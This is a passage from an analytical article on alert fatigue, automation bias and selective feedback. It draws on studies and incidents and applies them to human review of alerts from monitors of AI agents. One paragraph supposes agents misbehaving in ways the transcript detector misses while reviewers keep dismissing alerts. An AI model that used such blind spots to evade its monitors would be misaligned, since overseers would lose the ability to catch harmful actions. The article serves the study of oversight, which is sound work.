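In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one, yet the two persuaded them about equally often (89% and 90%). The students apparently had some idea that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable but did not act on that idea. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations without feedback, also found no overall learning over time.

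In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Seeing the real outcome after each case made them move further towards the AI's predictions, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved much less, and the gain was significant in only one of two experiments.

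One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People relied on the AI less in the next case after learning that following it had made their prediction worse. Ahn and colleagues count both kinds of extreme revision as errors, though in their data going moderately past the prediction still improved accuracy.

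### When most answers are "nothing there"

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, obeying the better detector was right nine times in ten, so students learned from feedback to obey it. In a queue with a PPV of 1%, reviewers would learn from the same feedback to dismiss alerts, because a reviewer who closed every alert unread would see that they had been right 99 times in 100.

This happens because "right" or "wrong" feedback gives every mistake the same weight. With the costs from the earlier transcript example, closing 100 alerts unread saves $5,000 in checks but leads to an expected loss of about $100,000. Feedback in dollars would show a net loss of about $95,000, while feedback on accuracy would show that 99% of the decisions were correct.

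Visual search experiments support the concern. When targets are rare, people require stronger evidence before reporting one, and Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every case. They suggest that having "no" answers confirmed so often strengthens the habit of giving them. Summaries after a block of cases had no reliable effect, but this finding rests on only six estimates, all from one publication.

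*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that rare targets made people stricter about calling a lesion a target only when they received feedback, and that they stayed stricter in the next block. This could affect reviewers who move from a queue with few true alerts to one with many.

Withholding case-by-case feedback might not prevent reviewers from becoming stricter about which alerts they accept as real. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites experiments in which people became stricter without feedback because they knew that targets were rare. Telling reviewers that the alerts have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1%, meaning that 1% of them are correct, could therefore have the same effect. Reviewers can't tell how much extra strictness is justified unless they also know how harmful a miss would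 be.

### A log that counts unread alerts as false

These experiments gave feedback on every case or on none. A review team gets feedback on only some cases, because its own decisions determine whether anyone observes the true outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are true, so the PPV is 5%. The reviewers have time to open 200 alerts, which they choose at random, and they close the other 800 unread. They find 10 true alerts and miss the other 40.

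| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Closed unread | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| What the log shows if "closed" means "false" | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The log now gives a PPV of 1%, a fifth of the real figure. If reviewers choose alerts at random and judge them correctly, then

recorded PPV = share of alerts opened × real PPV

Suppose a check costs $50 and prevents a loss of $2,000 when the alert is true. Checking is worthwhile if the PPV is above 2.5%. The real PPV is 5%, but a manager who reads the log will conclude that the team should check less. If the team opens only 40 of the next 1,000 alerts, it will find about two true ones, and the recorded PPV will fall to 0.2%. The recorded PPV falls each time the team checks a smaller share of the alerts, even though the detector hasn't changed.

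Leaving unread alerts out of the calculation gives 10 out of 200, the correct 5%, but only because the reviewers chose alerts at random. If they had picked the 200 most suspicious alerts and found 30 true ones, the PPV would have been 15% for the opened alerts and 2.5% for the unread ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. Testing a model only on those patients can misstate its performance. In a review queue, someone would have to read a sample of the unread alerts to estimate how many were true.

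Software trained on analysts' decisions can repeat their errors. *REFINE* (2026) describes an AI system for triaging security alerts that takes its labels from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss. The paper acknowledges that these labels reflect one organisation's priorities and tolerance of risk. According to Ndichu and colleagues, developers commonly train alert filters on analysts' triage decisions. A filter trained on alerts that people closed unread could learn to remove similar alerts before anyone sees them, so the team would receive no feedback on them.

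The 2018 paper on selective labels proposes learning from experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. This is sensible if they agree because they can recognise harmless cases. But if they all dismiss one rule's alerts because the rule has a bad reputation, their agreement doesn't show how accurate the rule is.

### How accurate feedback can still mislead

Even if every feedback message is correct, the messages a reviewer receives can mislead them about how often alerts are true. Suppose ten reviewers share the 200 opened alerts equally. With a PPV of 5%, the chance that all 20 of a reviewer's alerts are false is about 36%, so three or four of the ten will see no true alert. If they respond by opening fewer alerts, they will have few chances to discover their mistake. A reviewer who happens to find three true alerts will keep opening them, and further experience will correct the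 inflated estimate. Underestimates of the PPV therefore tend to last longer than overestimates.

False alarms can also make a stronger impression than true alerts. A reviewer woken at 3 a.m. for a harmless transcript learns within minutes that the alert was false. Based on evidence from Strickland and colleagues, such a recent and surprising error could outweigh a long record of good alerts, at least for a while.

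Successes are harder to see because an investigator takes over when a reviewer escalates a true alert, and the reviewer may never hear the result. Suppose the team in the example escalates its 10 true alerts and hears back about two. It has seen 190 false alarms and two confirmed successes, which would suggest a PPV of about 1%, even though it judged all 200 alerts correctly. If the investigator revokes an agent's access in time, there is also no damage to show that the alert was useful.

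Reviewers usually learn late, if at all, that they wrongly closed an alert. They find out only if someone traces the damage back to the alert and tells them. Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes are often delayed or have several possible causes, and Berger and colleagues note that delay and noise both obstruct learning. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which delayed feedback disrupted implicit learning, the kind behind habits, but left deliberate learning intact. A reviewer who hears in June about an alert they closed in March might therefore revise their opinion of the detector but keep closing alerts as quickly as before.

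## When reviewers accept wrong flags and trust silence

Reviewers can also give a detector too much weight. Automation bias is following an automated cue without adequate checking. People may then act on a wrong alert, or miss a real problem because no alert came. Complacency is checking too little because the detector is usually right. The two often occur together, but not always. A complacent reviewer makes no errors until the detector does, and a reviewer who reads every transcript in full can still be swayed by the flag at the top.

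### Telling bias from reasonable trust

Anyone who relies on an imperfect detector will sometimes repeat its errors, so one such error is weak evidence of complacency. Suppose 90% of a detector's alerts are true, a check costs $50 and acting on a false alert wastes $200. Checking an alert before acting would save $20 on average, less than the check costs, so it is sensible not to check even though one action in ten will be needless. If acting on a false alert instead wastes $5,000, a check saves $500 on average, and skipping it is complacent.

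To identify automation bias, researchers need cases with known answers and a comparison group that works without the detector. If people who see wrong flags on harmless cases judge more of those cases harmful than the comparison group does, the flags caused the extra errors. Eye tracking can show whether the people who saw the flags also searched less.

### Boxes on mammograms

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on medical images. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes earlier experiments in which people without medical training searched mammograms for rare cancers. A box around the cancer helped them find it, but they missed many more cancers when the box was in the wrong place or there was no box. Kunar attributes this to people coming to depend on the software instead of their own judgement.

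Only some of those misses are good evidence of bias. In Kunar's first 2022 experiment, people searched 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software left 695 images unmarked, and 20 of these (3%) contained a cancer, compared with 10% of all images, so it was reasonable to want more evidence before reporting a cancer in an unmarked image. The other 305 images had a box, and 80 of them (26%) contained a cancer, though in 20 of those the cancer was outside the box. That rate justified a thorough search, so someone who looked inside the box, found nothing and moved on was relying on the software too much.

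Telling people how accurate detection software is can make their decisions worse. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested 645 people on 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer. One group had no software. The other groups used software that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and half of these groups were told the figure. Knowing the figure did not change how many cancers people missed, but it increased their false alarms with the 33% and 67% versions, though not with the 83% version.

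The wording may be partly responsible. Participants read that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time" (or 67%, or 33%), which is a hit rate. But every version also drew a box on 47 of the 188 healthy images, so most boxes were wrong. In the 67% version, only 8 of 57 boxes marked a cancer, a PPV of 14%. Anyone who took 67% for the PPV would have trusted the boxes far too much. That misreading can't be the whole explanation, because the 83% version had a PPV of only 17% and should have led to extra false alarms too.

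Kunar and colleagues warn that transparency may lead to "overtrust". However, people who knew the software's accuracy did not raise significantly more false alarms than people who had no software, and people who used the 33% version without knowing its accuracy raised fewer. Telling people the accuracy seems to have removed some caution rather than made them unusually credulous. The reported rates also combine healthy images with and without a box, so we can't tell from them how many errors came from believing a false box. Dixon's gauge experiment is more direct evidence that false alerts persuade people, since students agreed with 35% of the false alerts while the gauge was in front of them.

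### Faces that fool both the software and the reviewer

People can also accept a wrong flag because the case looks convincing. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 people without training in face comparison whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each person judged 12 pairs chosen with one of four commercial face recognition algorithms. Three pairs were true matches. The other nine were false matches, which are pairs of different people that the algorithm would accept as the same person at some security setting.

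A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of faces a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are between people the algorithm scores as more alike. The researchers sorted the false matches into three bands by score. The rates in the table are the shares of different-person pairs that the algorithm would declare matches at the thresholds on either side of each band. The middle "accepted" figure is calculated from the reported d' and criterion.

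| Algorithm's false-match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

Reviewers still caught about 79% of the false matches in the strictest band, down from about 92%, so the share they accepted more than doubled. The paper's discussion incorrectly states that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the highest threshold.

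The reviewers never saw the algorithm's decisions, so these errors were not automation bias. The hardest pairs looked alike to people as well as to the software, so a second opinion was least useful where the algorithm was most confidently wrong. Edakoth and colleagues note that reviewers at work often do see information from the algorithm, which could make them less likely to catch its errors.

A strict threshold is still much safer. In a million comparisons of different people, a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with the acceptance rates in the table would accept about 88 of them. A rate of 1 in 100,000 gives ten, and reviewers would accept about two. Both acceptance estimates are probably too high, because the researchers picked the highest-scoring false matches in each band.

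Besides accepting some wrong matches, reviewers recognised only 67% of the true ones. Real reviewers might do better, because the test used the lowest-scoring true matches available above the strictest band, and people who saw mostly non-matching faces may have become more likely to answer "different".

The algorithm seemed to matter too. In the strictest band, reviewers accepted between about 17% and 29% of the false matches, depending on which algorithm had supplied them. But each algorithm supplied only three such pairs, so a few unusually similar faces could account for the difference.

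### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, armed police went to Kenwood High School in Maryland because of a false alert that reviewers had correctly rejected. Omnilert, the gun-detection software connected to the school's cameras, had flagged a student holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

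| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Four teenagers sued the county, the school board and Omnilert in November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says on its *Omnilert Litigation* page that officers with drawn guns made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them.

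The officials who cancelled the alert judged it correctly and quickly. The vendor's reviewers are harder to assess. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first and forwarded it. According to the lawsuit, the software estimated a 90% probability of a gun, which may have swayed them. The image may also have been ambiguous. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a local news outlet, that it still looked like a gun to most people, while the student said it looked like a bag of chips.

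Forwarding an unclear image to another reviewer can be reasonable even when sending police would not be, because a second look has much milder consequences. The vendor's staff also weren't approving every flag. Matthews cites a report by Maryland's inspector general for education, which found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects that the software had flagged.

The armed response happened because the cancellation did not reach everyone who might act on the alert. According to the inspector general's report, quoted in The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general warned that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

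Under the district's procedure, the principal received alerts only for awareness, and the central safety office decided whether to call the police. The inspector general could not confirm that principals had attended training on the system because the district provided no attendance records. The timeline doesn't show whether the principal trusted the software too much or looked at the image and independently saw a gun.

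The officers had even less information. As the district describes it, the report they were responding to mentioned a person with a weapon but not the software or the cancellation. Someone who doesn't know that a call began with an automated alert can't consider the detector's track record. The inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

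The safety office had already rejected the alert, so more sceptical reviewers there would not have prevented any of this. An audit of that office's decisions alone would have counted the case as a success. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that cancellations enter the police dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers.

### Dismissing alerts and trusting silence at once

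Staff who receive Omnilert's alerts have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district required a call to the police. In their lawsuit, the teenagers treat the rest as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that warranted a closer look.

Staff learn nothing from false alarms about the guns the software misses. In a separate lawsuit, a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's software was running but did not detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. The student's lawyers argue that the company failed to disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit detection. The court has not established these claims, and they concern the software's performance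 rather than whether the lack of an alert reassured staff.

The transcript detector from the earlier example could lead a team to make both mistakes. Nearly all of its alerts are false, so reviewers get used to closing them, and it misses so little that nobody reads the transcripts it leaves unflagged. Suppose agents start to misbehave in ways the detector doesn't catch, and its hit rate drops from 98% to 50%. Misses rise from 2 to 50, but the queue shrinks only from 10,097 alerts to 10,049. The PPV falls from 1% to 0.5%, which a reviewer who opens 100 alerts a week would be unlikely to notice, so the team would go on dismissing alerts and trusting silence.

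Reviewers could still reasonably skip any particular unflagged transcript, because only about one in 20,000 would be harmful. But they would be complacent to assume that the detector still catches 98% of harmful transcripts if nobody has tested it recently.

People's use of a detector also depends on how they receive its advice. When Kunar let participants choose whether to see the software's boxes, they chose to see them on only 34% of images. People may therefore leave an optional aid unused even if they would rely on it when it appeared automatically.

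### What a general instruction changes

A manager might tell reviewers to trust the detector more if they are dismissing true alerts, or less if they are escalating false ones. Either instruction mainly changes how much evidence reviewers demand before escalating. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 alerts, 50 of them true, and a reviewer with a d' of 2.12 escalates 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. The table shows what could happen if the reviewer demands more or less evidence but their ability to tell true alerts from false ones stays the same.

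| Instruction | True alerts escalated | True alerts dismissed | False alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trust it more" | 48 | 2 | 337 |
| None | 45 | 5 | 190 |
| "Trust it less" | 35 | 15 | 52 |

Telling this reviewer to trust the detector less would prevent 138 needless escalations, but the reviewer would also dismiss ten more true alerts, about one for every 14 escalations avoided. That is worthwhile only if dismissing a true alert does less harm than 14 needless escalations. In a queue of alerts about dangerous AI behaviour, it would probably do far more.

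A general instruction to trust the detector more or less may also push compliance (acting on alerts) and reliance (trusting silence) in the same direction when they need to move in opposite ones. After the transcript detector's hit rate falls to 50%, the chance that an alert is true is still ten times the 0.05% that justifies a check, so reviewers should keep opening alerts but trust the detector's silence less.

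Changing the order of work can reduce misses without increasing false alarms. In Kunar's second experiment, people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each mammogram before the boxes appeared than when the boxes appeared with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. But the experiment was small, and searching first may have a drawback. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who knew the software would mark the image afterwards looked at less of it on their first search than people without the software.

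## What happens in security operations teams

Security operations centres are the closest established counterpart to an AI review queue. Their analysts read records of software and user activity flagged by an automated rule, and they seldom find an attack. Although analysts have worked this way for decades, the evidence on discounting consists mostly of interviews, alert counts from a few centres, one small experiment and reviews of large breaches.

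### From alert to decision

Intrusion detectors, antivirus programs and other tools send their alerts to a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management), which combines them with logs and facts about the network. When the combined data match a rule the analysts have set up, the system puts an alert in an analyst's queue. The analyst looks for an innocent explanation, often by following a written procedure called a playbook, and closes the alert or escalates it. Analysts at an outside security provider often can't act on a problem themselves, so they notify the customer, who decides what to do.

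Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. But only six agreed that intrusion detectors were inadequate, while seven disagreed. Many evidently thought a detector could raise a lot of false alerts and still be good at finding attacks.

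The interviews suggest that analysts often lack the information to judge an alert. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Analysts who work for government customers may never see a diagram of the network they are defending, because it is classified.

Analysts also face pressure both to dismiss alerts and to report them. Some centres judge them by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. But analysts at outside providers worry about looking incompetent if they miss something, and one engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most were afraid not to report an alert to the customer.

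### False alarms and benign triggers

One interviewee estimated that 99% of the centre's alerts were false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of these were benign triggers, another interviewee's term for correct detections that the organisation has a legitimate reason to ignore. For example, a detector may report that a computer runs an outdated and vulnerable version of Java, which the company knowingly keeps because its other software needs it. A false alarm, by contrast, is an alert raised when no security-related event has taken place.

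The line between them isn't always clear. One customer sold folding tables known as drop tables, and each sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule had matched the text correctly, but the text had nothing to do with a database.

An analyst who has closed 99 alerts about old Java has learned that the company tolerates old Java. They can reasonably ignore the next such alert from the same machine, but they have no new reason to doubt the detector when it reports a stolen password. To stop the needless alerts, the team needs to configure the detector with a list of machines that are allowed to run old Java. Making the detector more accurate would not help, just as better sensors would have removed few of the needless alarms in the children's hospital described earlier.

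But a benign trigger takes as long to check as a false alarm. If a "true" alert means one that requires action, both lower the positive predictive value (PPV) equally.

The 99% figure is one person's impression, and so is the claim that most false positives are benign triggers. Survey respondents reported very different rates for their own queues. One said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

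### What the alert counts show

The earlier figure, that only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analysed 115.6 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility. The centre averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020. The researchers and the centre's analysts sorted the alerts from the later period by cause.

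| Cause | Alerts, December 2020 to July 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The PPV is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real problems, but at least 27% if failed ones count too. The lower figure also depends on the centre counting each alert separately, because only three successful attacks raised those 1,114 alerts. One attack raised 1,101 of them, because the attacker used a hijacked server to scan other machines and guess their passwords, while another raised only one.

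Many of the benign triggers had little to do with suspicious behaviour. About 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed, and 2.7 million came from tests that outside security firms ran for the centre. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

An automatic system handled 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At ten minutes each, these would take 2,300 hours a day, so the team must leave most of them unopened.

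Even so, the team found attacks in this queue. The incident records list 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Seven raised relevant network alerts, and the centre detected all seven that way. One was an internal account mining cryptocurrency, and its only alert arrived on a day with nearly 25,000 others. The other four raised no relevant network alert and were discovered through account owners or other outside reports and tools. Among known attacks, then, the misses were the detector's rather than the analysts', but the records would not include an attack that went undiscovered because an analyst wrongly closed its alert.

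Detection could still be slow. The attacker who hijacked the server broke in at 3:42 one morning, and the first alert came two minutes later. An analyst recognised the attack and blocked the server at 7:11. Yang and colleagues found that the centre discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., although it operates around the clock. Thin night staffing would explain the delay even if analysts trusted the alerts.

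In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the security centre of a large internet company, which receives tens of thousands of raw alerts a day. An analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a severe alert. About 40% of the alerts they examined kept recurring, some for more than a week. The share may be lower across all alerts, because their sample favoured cases that the company's older tool had handled badly. They think many alerts recurred because earlier investigations had not found how the attacker got in, though a repeated alert is easy to dismiss as old news.

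That older tool used a language model to investigate alerts and reported a high success rate, but a manual audit found that only 64.7% of its investigations succeeded. Its replacement, SherAgent, has processed 53,849 alerts. Staff spot-checked 980 of these cases and found more than 96% correct. Each investigation takes under four minutes and costs less than ten cents, so a company can investigate alerts that people would never have time to open. Analysts must still decide how far to trust the tool's conclusions, and the audit of the older tool shows that a tool's self-reported success rate is unreliable.

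### An experiment with two false-alert shares

Alert counts from one centre can't show how the same analysts would have responded to a more accurate detector. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, compared two groups working through simulated alert queues. The 52 volunteers, mostly students, played junior analysts. Each alert reported logins to one account from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. A playbook explained how to recognise harmless cases, such as a user who was probably on a VPN, which can make them appear to be in another city.

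After five training alerts, each participant decided whether to escalate each of 50 more. The false alert rate was 50% for one group and 86% for the other. Nobody learned how accurate the detector was or received feedback on the 50 decisions. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check, which left 51 participants.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
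| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alerts each person saw | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Hit rate: mean (median) | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.69 (0.86) |
| Precision: mean (median) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Share of decisions that were correct: mean | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Time on the task: median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

Precision, the share of escalated alerts that were true, was much lower in the 86% group (p < .001). The difference in hit rates was not statistically significant (p = .098). The 86% group also took about 40% longer.

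Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw few true alerts escalated doubtful ones to be safe, or got too little practice at telling the two kinds apart. But the lower base rate of true alerts is enough to explain most of the gap. In the 50% group, a hit rate of 0.78 and a precision of 0.80 imply that people wrongly escalated about 20% of the false alerts. If they had behaved in exactly the same way with 7 true and 43 false alerts, they would have escalated about 5.5 true ones and 8.6 false ones:

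expected precision = (0.78 × 7) / (0.78 × 7 + 0.20 × 43) = 0.39

The 86% group's actual mean was 0.42.

The share of correct decisions gives another estimate of wrongful escalation, about 28% of false alerts in the 50% group and 23% in the 86% group. The estimates differ because averages taken across people don't combine exactly. Using the 28% figure, the expected precision falls to 0.31. Neither calculation suggests that the 86% group was more inclined to escalate a false alert. They escalated more false alerts because they saw 43 of them, compared with 25 in the 50% group.

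A stricter criterion would produce both a lower hit rate and fewer wrongful escalations, and discounting could lead people to adopt one. But each person saw only seven true alerts, so each miss lowers their hit rate by 14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in hit rate, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from 21 points lower in the 86% group to 3 points higher. The medians differ in the opposite direction from the means. The experiment therefore neither shows discounting nor rules it out.

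The choice of which alerts to count as true also changes the result. Roden's master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), apparently describes the same experiment, since the group sizes and average times match, but it counts only two of the second group's 50 alerts as true, rather than seven. By that count, the second group, which had more false alerts, caught 98% of true alerts, while the first group caught 84%. In a companion paper, *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) found at least one alert that weak performers classified correctly more often than strong performers did, which suggests that the alert was misleading.

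The thesis also casts doubt on the difference in speed. Roden had accidentally put an entire class of 20 students in the 50% group. People who volunteered individually took longer, an average of 23.6 minutes, and most of them were in the other group. They may have been slower because they took the task more seriously.

Only two participants had worked in cybersecurity, both in the 50% group. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate security incidents, says second-tier analysts catch 85–90% of true alerts and reject 70–80% of false ones. The participants weren't far below those rates, but they had a playbook and only one type of alert to learn.

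An experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden cite, comes closer to testing the effect of past false alerts. The researchers trained people on sets in which either 52% or 12% of alerts were true, then tested everyone on a set with 32%. The 52% group caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. Distrust alone would have made the 12% group catch fewer threats but also raise fewer false alarms, so it seems more likely that they had seen too few attacks to learn what one looks like.

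### How dismissal becomes permanent

Unlike the participants, a working analyst can stop a troublesome alert from appearing at all. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with a constant stream of poor alerts. A narrower method is to add an exclusion, a condition under which a detection rule produces no alert. For example, one rule flags programs that read a part of Windows' memory from which attackers steal passwords. In November 2021, after some false positives, a maintainer added one line to exempt a program called taskhostw.exe.

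In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) tracked such exclusions through 8,234 revisions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules with contributors from many organisations. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Half of the removals happened within six months, and hardly any came after two years.

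This is probably because a rule draws attention when it fires too often, but not when it wrongly stays silent. The person who adds an exclusion is looking at an annoying alert and knows what caused it. To remove the exclusion later, someone would have to find out why it was added and whether the reason still holds, and no alert would prompt them to check.

Maintainers don't seem to pay more attention to the exclusions that matter most. When a rule is the only one in the collection that covers an attack technique, its exclusions leave a gap that no other rule fills. These exclusions lasted about as long as the others (p = .49), but there were only 71 of them, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

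Most exclusions are probably sensible, and a program that was harmless in 2021 may well be harmless today. The danger depends on how the exclusion identifies the program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of exclusions based on a file's name or location just by choosing a suitable filename.

Suppose a rule raises 1,000 alerts a month. A backup program causes 980 of them, and 5 of the other 20 are true, so the PPV is 0.5%. Excluding the backup program raises the PPV to 25%, which gives analysts good reason to take the rule seriously again. But if the exclusion checks only the filename, an attacker can give malware the same name and raise no alert. The PPV will still look good because it doesn't count missed attacks. An analyst who distrusts a rule too much may change their mind after its next true alert, but an exclusion can prevent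 that alert from appearing.

A security centre that tunes rules for one company's network might review them more often than SigmaHQ does, or less often because its exclusions aren't public. Companies that use SigmaHQ's rules inherit its exclusions, including those for software they don't run.

Software that imitates analysts' past decisions can close alerts without anyone writing an exclusion, so later analysts may have no written rule to question. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT.

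### Three breaches with warnings

Investigators sometimes find after a breach that a detector had raised a correct alert and nobody had acted on it. The cry-wolf effect is one possible cause, but so are overload, unclear responsibility and missing context.

In 2013, thieves stole the financial and personal information of up to 110 million customers of the US retailer Target, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The staff report found that Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings" from its security software. Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014) notes that the committee's staff relied on information that was already public. Much of what we know about the alerts comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014). A monitoring team in Bangalore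 documented the intrusion and warned the main security team in Minneapolis, which did not react. More alerts on 2 December led to a second warning, which also got no response. Nobody Bloomberg interviewed could explain why. The Daily Dot reported that Target told Congress its investigators reviewed what had happened only after the Justice Department notified the company of the breach in mid-December.

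Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alert. Target's security staff had switched off a function that would have automatically deleted the malware, and many centres do this because they don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt the business. But a team can refuse to let a detector delete files and still investigate its alerts. The Bangalore analysts clearly took the alert seriously, so the failure came after they escalated it. We would need to know how many other warnings Minneapolis had received, and whose job it was to answer this one, to tell whether the cause was distrust, overload or unclear responsibility.

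**Ireland's health service, 2021.** The official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), gives a much fuller record. An employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. The attackers spent eight weeks inside the network before they encrypted its systems on 14 May, and health services across the country had to use pen and paper.

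| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two common attack tools on the first infected computer |
| 10 May | A hospital identifies malicious activity on one of its servers |
| 12 May | Another hospital tells the HSE's central technology office about alerts of malicious activity |
| 13 May | The HSE's antivirus provider emails its security team about threats that nobody has dealt with |

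The antivirus software detected the tools on 31 March but did not block them because it was in monitor-only mode, according to a passage from the report reproduced on the security site Cybertzar. As at Target, the software could only warn, so any response depended on someone reading the warning.

PwC found that the HSE did not open an investigation after several detections. There is good evidence that responsibility was unclear and that there were too few staff. *On the Irish Health Services Executive Hack* (Schneier, 2022) summarises the findings that no single senior person was responsible for cybersecurity and that the security managers had been diverted from their normal work to check the COVID-19 vaccination system. Nothing in these findings suggests that staff ignored the alerts because earlier ones had been false. One hospital and the Department of Health stopped the same attackers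 from striking their own networks on 13 May, so warnings about this attack could lead to action where someone was able to respond.

In March 2023, security products began to flag a desktop phone app made by the software company 3CX, about a week before 3CX confirmed that attackers had planted malware in official releases. Customers asked on the company's public support forum whether the alerts were false positives. They had noticed the alerts, so overload is a poor explanation. The alerts more likely looked like false alarms because the app came from a known supplier through its normal channel and carried a valid digital signature. Responsibility was also unclear, since 3CX's support staff suggested that customers raise the matter with the makers of their security products. The detector's earlier mistakes may have led some customers to distrust it, but the signature could have misled even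 someone with no experience of the detector.

In all three cases, at least some people noticed the warnings. Distrust of the detector is plausible at Target and possible among 3CX's customers, but the evidence doesn't support it in Ireland.

Post-mortems can't show how common such failures are, because organisations write them only after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a team closes 200,000 alerts in a year, 20 of which were true. Nineteen of the attackers give up or run into another defence, while one steals the customer database. The review will describe the one correct alert about the theft that somebody ignored. It will leave out the other 19, so readers can't tell how often the team dismisses true alerts. It will also leave out the 199,980 false alerts, which readers would need to judge whether closing the one about the theft was reasonable at the time.

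After an attack, investigators also know where to look. At the supercomputing centre, the attacker who hijacked the server had scanned it a month earlier, and the scans had raised five alerts. Yang and colleagues found those alerts by searching a year of records for the attacker's address. An analyst at the time would have had to pick them out from roughly 25,000 alerts a day, many of them about scans that led to no attack. A centre could avoid relying on hindsight by injecting test attacks and counting how many its analysts escalate.

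## How flags about AI systems are reviewed

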